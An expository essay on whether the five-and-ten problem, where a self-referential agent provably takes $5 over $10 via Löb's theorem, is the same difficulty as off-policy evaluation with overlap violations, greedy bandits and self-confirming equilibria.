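# Untried actions and logically impossible actions: how the two problems differ

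## The five-and-ten problem and the overlap condition

The five-and-ten problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among actions. An agent that cares only about money and can reason about its own program chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note. The $10 note is the better choice, yet some formally specified agents take the $5. The problem goes back at least to a 2013 technical note by Benya Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

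Statisticians face a similar-looking problem when they learn from records. A hospital or an online shop logs what it did in each case and what followed, and its analysts want to know how a different rule would have done in the same cases. If the old rule never took some action that the new rule would take, the log contains no results for that action, however long it is. Both problems require the value of an action that did not happen, and both can lead to division by zero, but it is less clear that they are the same problem.

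### Two short programs

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, state the five-and-ten problem as a pair of programs. One is the universe, which runs the agent and pays out whatever the agent takes. The other is the agent. In outline:

```
Universe:
    if Agent outputs 10, pay 10
    if Agent outputs 5, pay 5

Agent:
    search for a long time for a proof of some sentence
        "Agent = 5 implies Universe = x, and
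         Agent = 10 implies Universe = y"
        (x and y each 0, 5 or 10)
    if the search turns up a proof with x greater than y, output 5
    otherwise, output 10
```

Given enough search time, the agent takes the $5, even though its rule looks reasonable. Demski and Garrabrant show this using Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. The $5 comes out ahead in only three of the nine possible pairs of payoffs (5 against 0, 10 against 0, 10 against 5), and anyone who reads the universe program can see that the $5 note pays 5 and the $10 note pays 10. One would therefore expect the search to find nothing and the agent to take its default, the $10.

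The agent program refers to itself, which looks circular. Programmers get round this with quining, a technique for self-reference that needs no word like "this". Tychonievich (2012) explains it through a paradox by the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, after whom it is named: "Yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation. The sentence refers to itself by containing a quoted copy of its own words. A program can do the same with a copy of its source code, and can then prove theorems about what that code outputs. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced Patrick LaVictoire's paper on Löb's theorem, quotes his introduction, where an algorithm with this kind of self-reference "considers its own output as part of the universe".

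The agent in the five-and-ten problem is part of the universe it reasons about, and its own choice is one more fact about that universe. Most models of choice leave this out. Demski and Garrabrant contrast such an agent with a man playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pixels, and he looks for the presses that score best. Nothing on the screen depends on how his brain works.

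For a deterministic agent, one whose program and input fix its action completely, which action it takes is a matter of logic. "This program outputs 5" is true or false in the same way as "91 is a prime number". Someone who has the source code must still run it or prove a theorem about it to know the output. Standard Bayesian theory assumes that an agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so a Bayesian agent that has its own source code should know its action before it acts. Demski and Garrabrant add that dropping this assumption does not remove the problem, because an agent with limited powers of reasoning may still work out what it is going to do.

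### Conditioning on an action of probability zero

The zero enters when the agent compares the notes in the usual Bayesian way, by conditional probability. For the $10 note the sum is

```
P(payoff 10 | takes 10) = P(payoff 10 and takes 10) / P(takes 10)
```

An onlooker who has no idea what the agent will do might assign probability 0.5 to its taking the $10. The universe pays 10 whenever the agent takes that note, so the probability that the agent takes it and gets 10 is also 0.5. The conditional probability of getting 10, given that the agent takes the $10, is therefore 0.5/0.5 = 1. Now suppose the agent does the same calculation after proving that it will take the $5. It assigns probability 0 to taking the $10, and therefore 0 to taking the $10 and getting 10, so the ratio is 0/0. The value of taking the $10 is then undefined rather than low, and the agent cannot compare it with the $5.

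*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) raises this objection to evidential decision theory, the view that an agent should value each action by conditioning on the proposition that it takes that action. In a deterministic world, an accurate enough description gives probability zero to every action but one. The paper also explains why adding a little uncertainty is a poor fix. Suppose an agent is almost certain to take a bad action, and would take the best one only if cosmic rays struck its circuits. The best action now has a probability above zero, so the agent can condition on it. But conditional on taking that action, the agent has damaged circuits and would pay a significant sum to be reset, so the action looks bad because of the damage that would have to occur for the agent to take it.

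A newcomer's objection is that people pick up the $10 without any of this. Demski answers it in the discussion under Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), a web post from the same series. A person who knows that he will take the $10 may well have absurd expectations about the alternative, for instance that he would have to be blind to take the $5. These expectations do no harm, since he takes the $10 anyway. An agent can instead take the $5, know that it does, and have absurd expectations about the $10 that keep it from changing course.

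Another commenter in the same discussion asked why an agent that already knows its choice should think about any other. Vladimir Nesov replied that an agent examining its own code to decide needs a response ready for whatever it finds, including that it takes the $5. If it does nothing with the finding, it had no reason to examine its code. This seems right, and it means the agent cannot leave the untaken note out of its reasoning.

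### Estimating a policy from records

Off-policy evaluation starts from a log of rounds in which a system observed some circumstances (a patient's symptoms, a shopper's query), took an action and recorded the reward. The logging policy is the rule that chose those actions. Analysts want to evaluate a target policy, which may never have run. Each policy assigns a probability to every action in any given circumstances. The estimand, the quantity to estimate, is the average reward the target policy would earn over the same kind of cases.

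A plain average of the log will not do, because it measures the logging policy. The usual correction is the inverse-propensity formula, in which "propensity" means the probability that the logging policy gave to the action it took:

```
estimate = (1/n) × Σ  reward_i × target(a_i | x_i) / logging(a_i | x_i)
```

Here *n* is the number of rounds, and *a_i* and *x_i* are the action and the circumstances in round *i*. If the logging policy takes an action a tenth of the time, that action appears in about a tenth of the records. Dividing by 0.1 corrects for this, and multiplying by the target probability weights the action by how often the target policy would take it.

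Suppose the logging policy takes the $10 note with probability 0.1 and the $5 note with probability 0.9, and the target policy always takes the $10 note. In 1,000 rounds, the log will hold about 100 records of the $10 note. Each has weight 1/0.1 = 10 and contributes $100. The other 900 or so records have weight 0/0.9 = 0. The total is about $10,000, and dividing by 1,000 rounds gives an estimate of about $10, the correct value. By chance, the number of $10 records typically differs from 100 by nine or ten, and each record of difference shifts the estimate by ten cents. For a target policy that takes each note half the time, the weights are 5 for the $10 note and about 0.56 for the $5 note, and the estimate is about $7.50.

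The formula depends on the overlap condition, also called positivity or support, which requires that every action the target policy may take had a non-zero chance under the logging policy in the same circumstances. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) lists it with two other standard assumptions. The first is that the recorded reward is the one the action would have brought in that case, whoever chose it. The second is that, given the recorded circumstances, the logging policy's choice was independent of the possible rewards. If all three hold, the data determine a single value for the estimand, so the estimand is what statisticians call identified.

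If the logging policy always takes the $5, each of the 1,000 records in the log has weight 0/1, and the formula returns $0 for a target policy worth $10. It would still return $0 after a million rounds. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that, in general, the formula is off by exactly the expected reward on the unsupported actions, those to which the logging policy gave probability zero, because that reward drops out of the sum.

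Whether the omission raises or lowers a policy's estimated value depends on the scale of rewards. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards between −1 and 0, in which a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7, and the bad one puts 0.6 of its probability on unsupported actions. If each of those actions has a reward of −1, the formula leaves out −0.6 and estimates the bad policy's value at −0.1, the same as the good one's. An algorithm that picks the highest estimate may then choose the bad policy, even with unlimited data.

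Such gaps are common in practice. Tamano points to clinical guidelines that rule out a treatment for certain patients and to advertising systems that show certain ads only when fixed criteria are met. Sachdeva and colleagues observe that in a film or music catalogue, the logging policy may give a nonzero chance to only a small percentage of the titles.

### Three kinds of zero

An action may be missing from a log because of chance, the logging rule, or the logic of the agent's program. The remedies differ so much that each case needs its own name.

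A *sampling zero* is an action that could have occurred but happened not to. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, illustrate it with a table of 246 people, sorted by two traits and by whether each person took some action. Fifteen people have neither trait, and all fifteen took the action. The table fits two different populations. In one, people with neither trait cannot go without the action. In the other, each of them has a 1 percent chance of going without it, and the sample was "unlucky", as Zivich and colleagues put it. In that second population, the chance of finding no such case among fifteen people is 0.99 to the fifteenth power, or about 86 percent. With 500 such people it falls below 1 percent. The table alone cannot distinguish the two populations, so an analyst has to know something about how the people came to take the action.

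More data removes a sampling zero when the circumstances fall into a few classes. But when they include something continuous, such as exact age, a finite sample will always leave some ages without a case. Analysts then use a statistical model, for example to estimate a figure for people aged 55 from people who are somewhat older and younger. Zivich and colleagues stress that this requires a further assumption, that the form of the model is right.

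A *structural zero* is an action that the logging rule never takes in the given circumstances. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives the example of a patient who reaches hospital more than 24 hours after the stroke and so is not eligible for clot-dissolving drugs under the guidelines. A registry with ten times as many late arrivals would provide no more evidence about how the drugs work in them. *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands*, written by clinical trial statisticians, also notes that a larger sample does not fix a structural violation. Zivich and colleagues list three remaining options, which are to drop the affected group from the question, ask about a different policy that respects the rule, or use a model to extrapolate from the patients who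 did get the drug.

The late patient could still receive the drug if a doctor broke the guideline, and the treatment would then have some outcome. Epidemiologists use the same category for harder cases. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* includes treatments that are "biologically or logically impossible" for some people, such as a hysterectomy for a person born without a uterus. That impossibility comes from the patient's body and the meaning of the operation, not from the decision-maker's program.

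A *logical zero* is an action whose occurrence contradicts the agent's known program. Computer scientists encounter logical zeros when they design communication protocols. In *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, a sender should stop transmitting a bit once it knows that the receiver will get the bit anyway. Having the sender check whether "if I stay silent, the bit will arrive" is true can involve a logical zero, because a sender that knows its protocol has it transmit at this moment also knows that "I stay silent" is false.

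An untried action can be a structural overlap violation for one party and a logical impossibility for another. Suppose a deterministic agent has taken the $5 in every recorded round. For an outside analyst, taking the $10 has logging probability zero, but she can imagine a different program in the agent's place, or take the $10 herself, without contradiction. The agent, reasoning from its own source code, has to suppose that this very program outputs something it provably does not output. Collecting more rounds helps neither of them. More reasoning doesn't help the agent in *Embedded Agency* either, because it takes the $5 only if its proof search runs long enough.

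One open question is whether the structural zero and the logical zero are a single difficulty. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, holds that they are at least closely related. He describes the obstacle as "untaken actions are not observable" and counts the false low valuations in proof-based agents as "another manifestation of the same problem". One can object that a hospital lacks evidence about a coherent possibility, whereas the agent must reason from a contradiction, and that these problems call for different remedies even if deliberate exploration would supply data in both cases.

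The other question is whether a fitted model removes the logical zero, or whether the modeller settled the counterfactual before any data came in. A learner that has only ever picked up $1, $2 and $5 notes could fit a line through the payoffs and predict a payoff of $10 for the $10 note, without proving anything about its own program or running into 0/0. It would then take the $10. But whoever wrote the payoff as a function of the note had already separated the agent's choice from the rest of the universe, and the agent in *Embedded Agency* has no such function to start from.

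## The case that both are one problem: untaken actions give no feedback

Garrabrant argues that the two problems are one. An agent that gives an action a low value does not take it, so it gets no feedback that could show the value is wrong. If this explains both the agent that takes the $5 and the hospital with no records of a treatment, then the logical impossibility of the agent's alternative matters less than it seems to, because it is one more way of ending up without evidence.

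### A market in mathematical sentences

The agent in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gets its probabilities from a logical inductor instead of searching for proofs. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) introduced logical inductors in *Logical Induction*. Ordinary probability theory can express doubt about a coin toss, but not about the 87,653rd digit of π, which anyone could compute given enough time. A logical inductor is a kind of market that prices sentences, including claims about such digits. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents expresses a probability of 50 percent. Each day, a slow theorem prover adds to the list of proven sentences, and computer programs trade shares.

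A market counts as a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonable limit on its computing time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. A market that offered "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day would fail this test, because a trader could buy one share a day and, once the prover had listed the sentence, gain 50 cents on every further share. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that some computable markets pass, though their algorithm is far too slow for practical use. They also prove that the prices in such a market reflect patterns well before the proofs arrive. If the digits of π are hard to predict, for example, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents.

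The test works only through profit and loss, so it does nothing about a wrong price from which no trader can profit.

### A bet with a refund

A conditional contract is a bet that the parties cancel if some condition fails. Someone might pay 90 cents for a promise of $1 if the $10 note pays in full, on condition that the agent takes that note. If the agent takes the $5, the buyer gets the 90 cents back. Sam Eisenstat, who answered two comments under Garrabrant's post, notes that traders can build such contracts out of ordinary shares. To buy one at price *p*, a trader buys one share of "the agent takes the $10 and it pays in full" and sells *p* shares of "the agent takes the $10". The result depends on what the agent does:

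```
agent takes the $5:                          0
agent takes the $10, which pays in full:     1 − p
agent takes the $10, which does not:         −p
```

The two trades together cost nothing when *p* equals the price of the first sentence divided by the price of the second. That ratio is the conditional probability, the fraction that became 0/0 for the agent with a proof of its own action.

Garrabrant's agent chooses between the notes once a day. Its utility is the value of the note divided by 10, so the $5 is worth 0.5 and the $10 is worth 1. Its rule is short:

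```
if expected utility given "takes 5" > expected utility given "takes 10":
    take 5
otherwise:
    take 10
```

Garrabrant describes a logical inductor that leads an agent to take $5 when it could take $10. A single trader starts with most of the market's money. It buys conditional contracts until the market's expected utility is about 0.5 for taking the $5, which is correct, and about 0 for taking the $10, which is far too low. The agent therefore takes the $5. The contracts on the $5 pay out as priced, so the trader breaks even on them. The contracts on the $10 lapse, and both sides get their money back. The trader loses nothing and does the same the next day.

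If the agent took the $10, the trader would owe nearly $1 on every contract it had sold for almost nothing. But the trader's own bets keep the agent from taking the $10, so the trader never has to pay. A better-informed trader can't correct the price either. It might buy the contracts on the $10 at a cent each, expecting to gain 99 cents on each one, but every day the agent doesn't take the $10 and the trader gets its cent back. It has too little money to move the price much, and it never earns more by being right. So no trader exploits the market, and the market passes the test.

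The argument shows that one such market exists, but not that most logical inductors behave this way. A commenter, William_S, asked whether the rich trader represents the real difficulty or is a curiosity. Eisenstat replied that the dynamics of these markets are hard to analyse, so researchers analyse something like the worst case instead. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real problems in very capable agents, but called that a difficult question. It is therefore unknown how often an agent of this kind would go wrong.

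William_S also proposed adding wealthy traders whose bets keep the probability of each action above some small minimum, so that the bad trader loses its money. Eisenstat did not see how this would work. The contracts lapse whenever the agent takes the $5, however likely the $10 seemed beforehand, so the bad trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10. This exchange may be the best evidence for Garrabrant's view. Even when the untaken action contradicts the agent's program, raising its probability does not correct the error. Only taking the action does, as with the hospital's missing treatment. Garrabrant considers making the agent take each action occasionally, but this causes other problems.

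The false proofs in the original five-and-ten problem, which he counts as the same phenomenon, escape refutation in a similar way. In classical logic, an "if" sentence with a false first half is true. Once the agent takes the $5, "if the agent takes the $10, the universe pays 0" is true, and no event can refute it. Similarly, in the market, no event ever makes the seller of a lapsed contract pay. Demski and Garrabrant describe a common pattern, in which a low valuation stops the agent from taking the action, and this may remove the feedback that would correct the valuation. They add that in the proof-based case, the false valuation also helps to make itself true, by way of Löb's theorem.

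### The same loop in statistics

As the previous section showed, when the log has no record of the $10 being taken, the inverse-propensity formula estimates the value of "always take the $10" at exactly $0. From the same log, it estimates the value of "always take the $5" at $5. Dividing both estimates by 10 gives the 0 and 0.5 that Garrabrant's trader brings about, and the formula produces them without any self-reference. An analyst who adopts the policy with the higher estimate keeps taking the $5, so next year's log again has no record of the $10.

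The error perpetuates itself only if it is an underestimate. When rewards are below zero, as in the example from Sachdeva and colleagues, the omission makes the untried policy look better than it is. If the log recorded each payment as its shortfall from $20, "always take the $10" would still be estimated at 0 but "always take the $5" at −15, so the analyst would switch to the $10 and find out what it pays. An underestimate can last indefinitely because, unlike an overestimate, it doesn't lead anyone to try the action and correct it.

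Learning as one goes does not necessarily help. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several actions and sees only the payoff of the one it chose. Suppose a greedy learner, which always takes the action with the highest current estimate, starts with an estimate of $4 for the $5 note and $3 for the $10 note, and treats each starting figure as one past observation. It takes the $5, and its estimate for that note rises to $4.50, then to $4.67, and on towards $5. Its estimate for the $10 note stays at $3 because it never takes that note. After 1,000 rounds the learner has $5,000 and could have had $10,000.

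Recent proofs about greedy learners also use the fact that an arm's score doesn't change while the learner isn't selecting it. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) relies on this, and *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) has a similar lemma for two arms. The learner can therefore return to the $10 only if its estimate for the $5 falls below $3. A run of bad luck could cause that if payoffs were random, but it can't happen with a note that always pays $5. The second paper also proves that a greedy learner with two unequal arms eventually stops switching, though it may settle on the worse arm. If it kept switching, it would sample both arms infinitely often, its estimates would converge to the true averages, and it would then stay with the better arm.

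The false starting estimate can come from accurate data. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) repeats a standard example in which each arm gives a reward of 1 or 0 and the learner begins by trying each arm once. Suppose the better arm happens to give 0 and the worse arm 1. The worse arm's average always stays above 0 because it includes one success, so a learner that always picks the arm with the higher average never tries the better arm again. If the better arm gives 1 nine times in ten and the worse arm half the time, this start has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percent. The paper also reports later proofs that such failures remain substantially likely even when the learner starts with many samples of each arm.

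In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) work out when a greedy learner is at risk of getting stuck on a worse arm. They define a decoy as a false account of the payoffs that is wrong about which arm is best but right about what its supposed best arm pays. "The $5 note pays $5 and the $10 note pays $3" is a decoy. A learner with this belief takes the $5, receives $5 and has no reason to change its mind. They prove that if the learner's assumptions allow a decoy, then after one trial of each arm there is some chance, possibly a very small one, that it stays on the decoy's arm forever. If its assumptions allow no decoy, its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. A learner that knew in advance that the two notes pay $15 in total would be safe, because on receiving $5 for one it could infer that the other pays $10. The theorem applies when the set of possible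 payoff functions is finite and the payoffs have random noise.

The definition of a decoy also fits the cases from decision theory, although Slivkins and colleagues do not discuss them. The values 0.5 and 0 in Garrabrant's market are right about the $5 and wrong about the $10, as are the payoffs of 5 and 0 in the false proof in *Embedded Agency*. Two other pairs in that agent's search, 10 against 0 and 10 against 5, would also have favoured the $5, but the $5 payout would have contradicted them. The pair on which the agent acts is therefore the only decoy of the three.

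### Older versions in economics

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, had already shown that even a learner who, unlike a greedy one, takes the value of information into account may stop experimenting too soon. He considered a seller who does not know the demand for his goods and chooses among a finite number of prices. The seller follows the best possible policy, given that he cares somewhat less about later profits than earlier ones, yet he may never learn the true demand. Economists later extended the result to much wider ranges of choice.

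The two notes show why. Suppose an agent knows that the $5 note pays $5 and thinks that the $10 note pays $10 with probability *q* and otherwise nothing. A payoff tomorrow is worth 0.9 times as much to it as the same payoff today. Taking the $5 for ever is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = $50. Trying the $10 once, and keeping to it only if it pays, is worth

```
q × 100  +  (1 − q) × 45
```

since a failure costs one round and leaves 0.9 × 50 = 45. The trial is worthwhile only if *q* is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. An agent with a lower *q* correctly declines, by its own lights, and so never finds out. With a discount factor of 0.99 the threshold falls to about 1 percent. At *q* = 0 no amount of patience makes the trial worthwhile.

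Game theorists call the resting point of this process a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines it as a state in which each player responds in the best way to his beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play but may be wrong about situations that never arise. For example, an employee who believes that her manager would dismiss her for asking for a rise does not ask. The manager would in fact have agreed, but nothing that happens at work will contradict her belief. In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) call such beliefs "superstitions". They see the same problem in the economist Robert Lucas's warning that regularities observed under one policy may not hold under another.

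Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) point out that the concept requires only that beliefs fit the observed outcomes, so players make no use of what they know about one another's interests. It is also hard to say which further restrictions would make the superstitions harmless. Fudenberg and Levine proposed a theorem giving conditions under which play would match a Nash equilibrium, where each player responds best to what the others would actually do. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, gave a counterexample.

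### What probability theory leaves open

The same gap appears in the mathematics of conditional expectation. The modern definition, which goes back to Andrey Kolmogorov, avoids dividing by zero. It treats the expected payoff given the agent's action as a function *g* that assigns a number to each note *a* and meets one requirement:

```
g(a) × P(takes a) = expected value of (payoff if the agent takes a, else 0)
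```

If the agent is certain to take the $5, the requirement for that note is *g*(5) × 1 = 5, so *g*(5) is 5. The requirement for the $10 note is *g*(10) × 0 = 0, which any value of *g*(10) satisfies. Mathematicians call the functions that meet these requirements versions of the conditional expectation. They can usually ignore the differences between versions, which affect only events of probability zero. But an agent needs *g*(10) to choose between the notes.

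Requiring the agent to act on its own valuations makes things worse. Suppose it takes whichever note *g* rates higher and is certain that it will take the $5. If *g*(10) were 10, it would take the $10, contradicting its certainty. Only versions of *g* that put *g*(10) at or below 5 are compatible with that certainty, so the correct value is ruled out.

A log generated by a rule that always takes the $5 has the same defect. The log would be identical whether the $10 note paid $10 or $3, so the data do not identify the $10 note's payoff.

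Some philosophers, including Karl Popper, take conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. The probability of receiving $10 given that the agent takes the $10 note is then defined even if the agent will certainly not take it. But the rule that connects it to ordinary probabilities multiplies it by the probability of taking the note, which is zero, so it can have any value from 0 to 1. If the condition is a contradiction, Popper's axioms give every statement probability 1, which doesn't help the agent choose a note.

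The definition of conditional probability in *Logical Induction* has the same effect, because it sets the conditional probability of every sentence to 1 whenever the condition has a price of zero. Given an action that the market has priced at zero, "the payoff is $10" and "the payoff is $0" both have probability 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this choice nonstandard but convenient, and say that readers may ignore such cases.

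In practice the market's price for "the agent takes the $10" may be tiny but not zero. Suppose it is a tenth of a cent, and the price of "the agent takes the $10 and it pays in full" is a thousandth of a cent. The conditional probability of full payment is then 1 percent, and raising the second price by less than a tenth of a cent would lift that probability to 99 percent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns to reject any easily listed series of refutable sentences, so the price of the agent's taking the $10 falls towards zero as the agent settles on the $5. The value of the $10 note then depends on the ratio of two prices that are both approaching zero, and the rich trader can set that ratio.

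### The objection that proofs would settle the matter

A commenter on Garrabrant's post, cousin_it, doubted that the difficulty goes deep. In an idealised setting, a proof-based agent with an oracle that determines whether any given program halts can choose correctly without special precautions. The first obstacle would then arise only from approximating that ideal.

Eisenstat conceded the point for this example. The sentence "if the agent takes the $10, its utility is 1" follows almost immediately from the definition of the utility. Suppose the designers make the market respect the elementary rules of logic and give every proven sentence a price of $1. Then "the agent takes the $10 and its utility is not 1" has a price of zero. As long as "the agent takes the $10" has a positive price, the agent's expected utility given that action is 1, however much money the rich trader bets, and the agent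 takes the $10.

His defence was that the example is only an illustration. Garrabrant is really concerned with decisions in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what each action would yield, and must generalise from experience instead. For example, the $10 note could be replaced with a voucher whose worth is the output of a program that takes a year to run, and the agent given an hour to choose. The agent could learn from earlier vouchers that such vouchers tend to pay well, but only if it had ever taken one. Otherwise, it would be in the same position as the analyst whose log has no record of the action.

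This defence succeeds, but it weakens the claim that there is a single problem. It covers agents that know their payoffs from experience, which closely resemble the greedy learner. The agent in *Embedded Agency* can prove from the universe's program that the $10 note pays $10, yet it still takes the $5 if its search is long enough, so its mistake cannot come from a missing record of the payoff. Eisenstat himself would have liked to carry more ideas over from the proof-based setting to the inductive one, but he thought the inductive setting was "a different kind of problem that will require new ideas".

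## The case that they differ in kind: missing evidence and contradictory suppositions

On one view, the two problems differ in kind. A hospital that has never given a treatment has too little evidence about it, whereas the agent in *Embedded Agency* follows a valid proof about an action that its own program rules out.

### A proof that makes itself true

Let P be this sentence:

```
if the agent outputs 5, the universe pays 5, and
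if the agent outputs 10, the universe pays 0
```

P is less absurd than it looks, because an "if" sentence with a false first half counts as true. The agent receives whichever amount it takes, so P is true if the agent takes the $5 and false if it takes the $10.

Demski and Garrabrant begin by supposing that there is a proof of P in the agent's formal system. This system could be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Four things follow:

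1. The agent's search, if it runs long enough, finds the proof.
2. P pairs a payoff of 5 for the $5 note with a payoff of 0 for the $10 note. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent outputs 5.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not output 10, so the second half of P is an "if" sentence with a false condition, and it is true too.

A proof of P would thus make P true. It remains to show that P has a proof. The four steps use only the text of the two programs, so one can carry them out inside the formal system, which gives a proof of "if P is provable, then P".

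Löb's theorem shows that a system like Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P" only when it can also prove P. This is surprising because a sound system seems like it should be able to prove that sentence for any P. For example, Peano arithmetic refutes "0 = 1", so if it proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would prove its own consistency. By Löb's theorem, it would then also prove "0 = 1". This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

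The proof of Löb's theorem uses quining. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Then:

```
(a) If L is provable, so is "if L is provable, then P".   [equivalent to L]
(b) If L is provable, so is "L is provable".              [proofs can be checked]
(c) So if L is provable, P is provable.                   [a, b]
(d) If P is provable, P is true.                          [the four steps above]
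(e) So if L is provable, P is true.                       [c, d]
(f) Line (e) is equivalent to L, so L is provable.
(g) So P is true.                                         [e, f]
```

Lines (a) to (g) are a proof of P. The agent's search finds this proof or a similar one, and the agent outputs 5. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious, although it contains no logical error.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, a web post, simplifies the agent's rule to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". The same proof works when "I will take the $5" replaces P, so the agent takes the $5. As the post says of a similar case, proving that you will do something is not a good reason to do it. The simplified rule also shows that the payoffs play almost no part in the argument.

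### What the proof needs

Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, but the agent searches only up to a limit. The first of the four steps holds only if the proof of P fits within that limit. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length fills this gap if the limit is large enough. An agent with a small limit finds no proof and takes the $10 by default.

The proof also depends on which action is the default. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by having their agent take the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 when it does not. If a designer swapped the roles, the agent would take the $10 because of an equally spurious proof that the $5 pays nothing. They therefore consider a more even-handed agent, which looks for any proof about what the two notes pay and takes whichever it proves pays more. If this agent tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, since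 it is very easy to prove that each note pays its face value.

For the even-handed agent, the derivation breaks at the second step. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) gave an early worked case of the problem in updateless decision theory (UDT), a proposed theory of choice that some writers modelled with proof-searching agents. When a commenter tried to extend the example to an agent that acts on the shortest proof, cousin_it replied that "if P is provable, then P" is no longer evident, because the agent might find a different proof earlier and act on that one. Löb's theorem does not apply without that statement.

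But this protection is weak. In cousin_it's own example, the agent does not search for proofs. A separate program gives it a proof that some action is best, and the agent checks the proof before acting on it. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The program looks only for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that every other action yields at most 5. By Löb's theorem it finds one, and the proof passes the check, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

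A designer could accidentally build a proof search that finds the spurious proof first. Suppose the world program runs a long computation before it pays out the 10. The genuine proof that the other action pays 10 must follow this computation, which makes it long, while the spurious proof can stay short because it concerns a branch the program never enters. A search that tries short proofs first, or starts with actions likely to have short proofs, may then find the spurious one. cousin_it adds that if the long branch paid 0 instead of 10, the agent might make the right choice for the wrong reason.

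*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, another web post, rejects the step from "P is provable" to P, partly on the grounds that "I know that I'm a money-optimizer" is an empirical claim that a person's behaviour can refute, not a theorem. This objection is fair against informal versions of the argument, in which the agent reasons that it loves money and would leave the $10 only if the note were worthless. But the agent in *Embedded Agency* uses no such premise. It outputs 5 on finding the proof because its program contains that instruction, which anyone can check by reading the program.

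Making the agent unsure of its situation does not help much either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is 95 percent sure it faces this problem can go through the same proof for the case where it does.

### Bounds and explosion

An analyst with no record of anyone taking the $10 note can still bound its reward. If she knows only that every reward lies between $0 and $20, her estimate for the note is the whole interval from $0 to $20. The economist Charles Manski made such intervals, which assume nothing about the missing cases beyond their limits, a standard tool.

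They are more informative when the log covers some of the cases. Say that a shop gave a voucher to 400 of its 1,000 customers, those 400 spent $12 on average, and nobody can spend less than $0 or more than $20. For the average spending if every customer had received a voucher, the limits are

```
lowest  = 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 0  = $4.80
highest = 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 20 = $16.80
```

The interval's width, $12, is the uncovered share times the range of rewards. When the log covers nobody, the uncovered share is 1 and the width is the full $20. Each value in the interval is correct in some possible world that agrees with the log, and one of them is correct in the actual world.

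The analyst can act on an interval, though her choice depends on which decision rule she uses. If she goes by the worst case, she keeps the $5, because the $10 note might pay nothing. If she wants to limit her possible regret, she takes the note, because taking it could cost her at most $5, while keeping the $5 could cost her up to $15.

The agent that has proved it will take the $5 is in a different position. "The agent takes the $10" contradicts that theorem, and every sentence follows from a contradiction, a principle logicians call explosion. The agent can therefore prove that if it takes the $10 it receives $0, and also that it receives $10, that it receives a million dollars and that it loses $50. The analyst's possible payoffs are alternatives that new facts may rule out, whereas the agent's conditional statements are all true at once, so new facts remove none of them. Even a guaranteed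 maximum of $20 doesn't help, because the agent can prove both that the payoff from taking the $10 is at most $20 and that it is a million. The agent has no worst case to compare with the $5, and the payoff it acts on depends on the order in which it searches for proofs.

### What would correct each error

If the note always pays the same, the analyst could learn what she wants to know by taking the $10 for one round. For the agent in *Embedded Agency*, a record of someone else taking the $10 and receiving $10 adds no information, because the universe program already contains it, and P can still be proved. A longer search would only let the agent find that proof.

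The greedy learner of the previous section goes wrong because it initially guesses that the $10 note is worth $3. If it had guessed $8, it would have taken the $10 in the first round, averaged that guess with the $10 payoff to get $9, and kept taking the $10. The Löb derivation contains no such guess. It never uses the line of the universe program that sets the payoff for the $10, so a designer could raise that payoff to a million dollars and the agent would still take the $5.

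Garrabrant's market agent falls between the greedy learner and the proof searcher. It assigns the $10 a low value because of a trader who starts with most of the money, and a different initial distribution of wealth could give a different result. In this respect it is more like the greedy learner, which may be why the argument that the two problems are one is most persuasive in that setting.

### Whether the agent's question has an answer

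The analyst cannot identify the payoff of the untaken action, but there is no dispute about what she is trying to estimate. For stroke patients who arrive too late for clot-dissolving drugs, she wants to estimate the average outcome they would have had with the drugs. Physics may have fixed their doctors' decisions in advance, but giving a patient the drug late involves no logical contradiction. The corresponding quantity for the agent is what it would receive if its program output 10, when the program provably outputs 5, and it is not obvious that this quantity exists.

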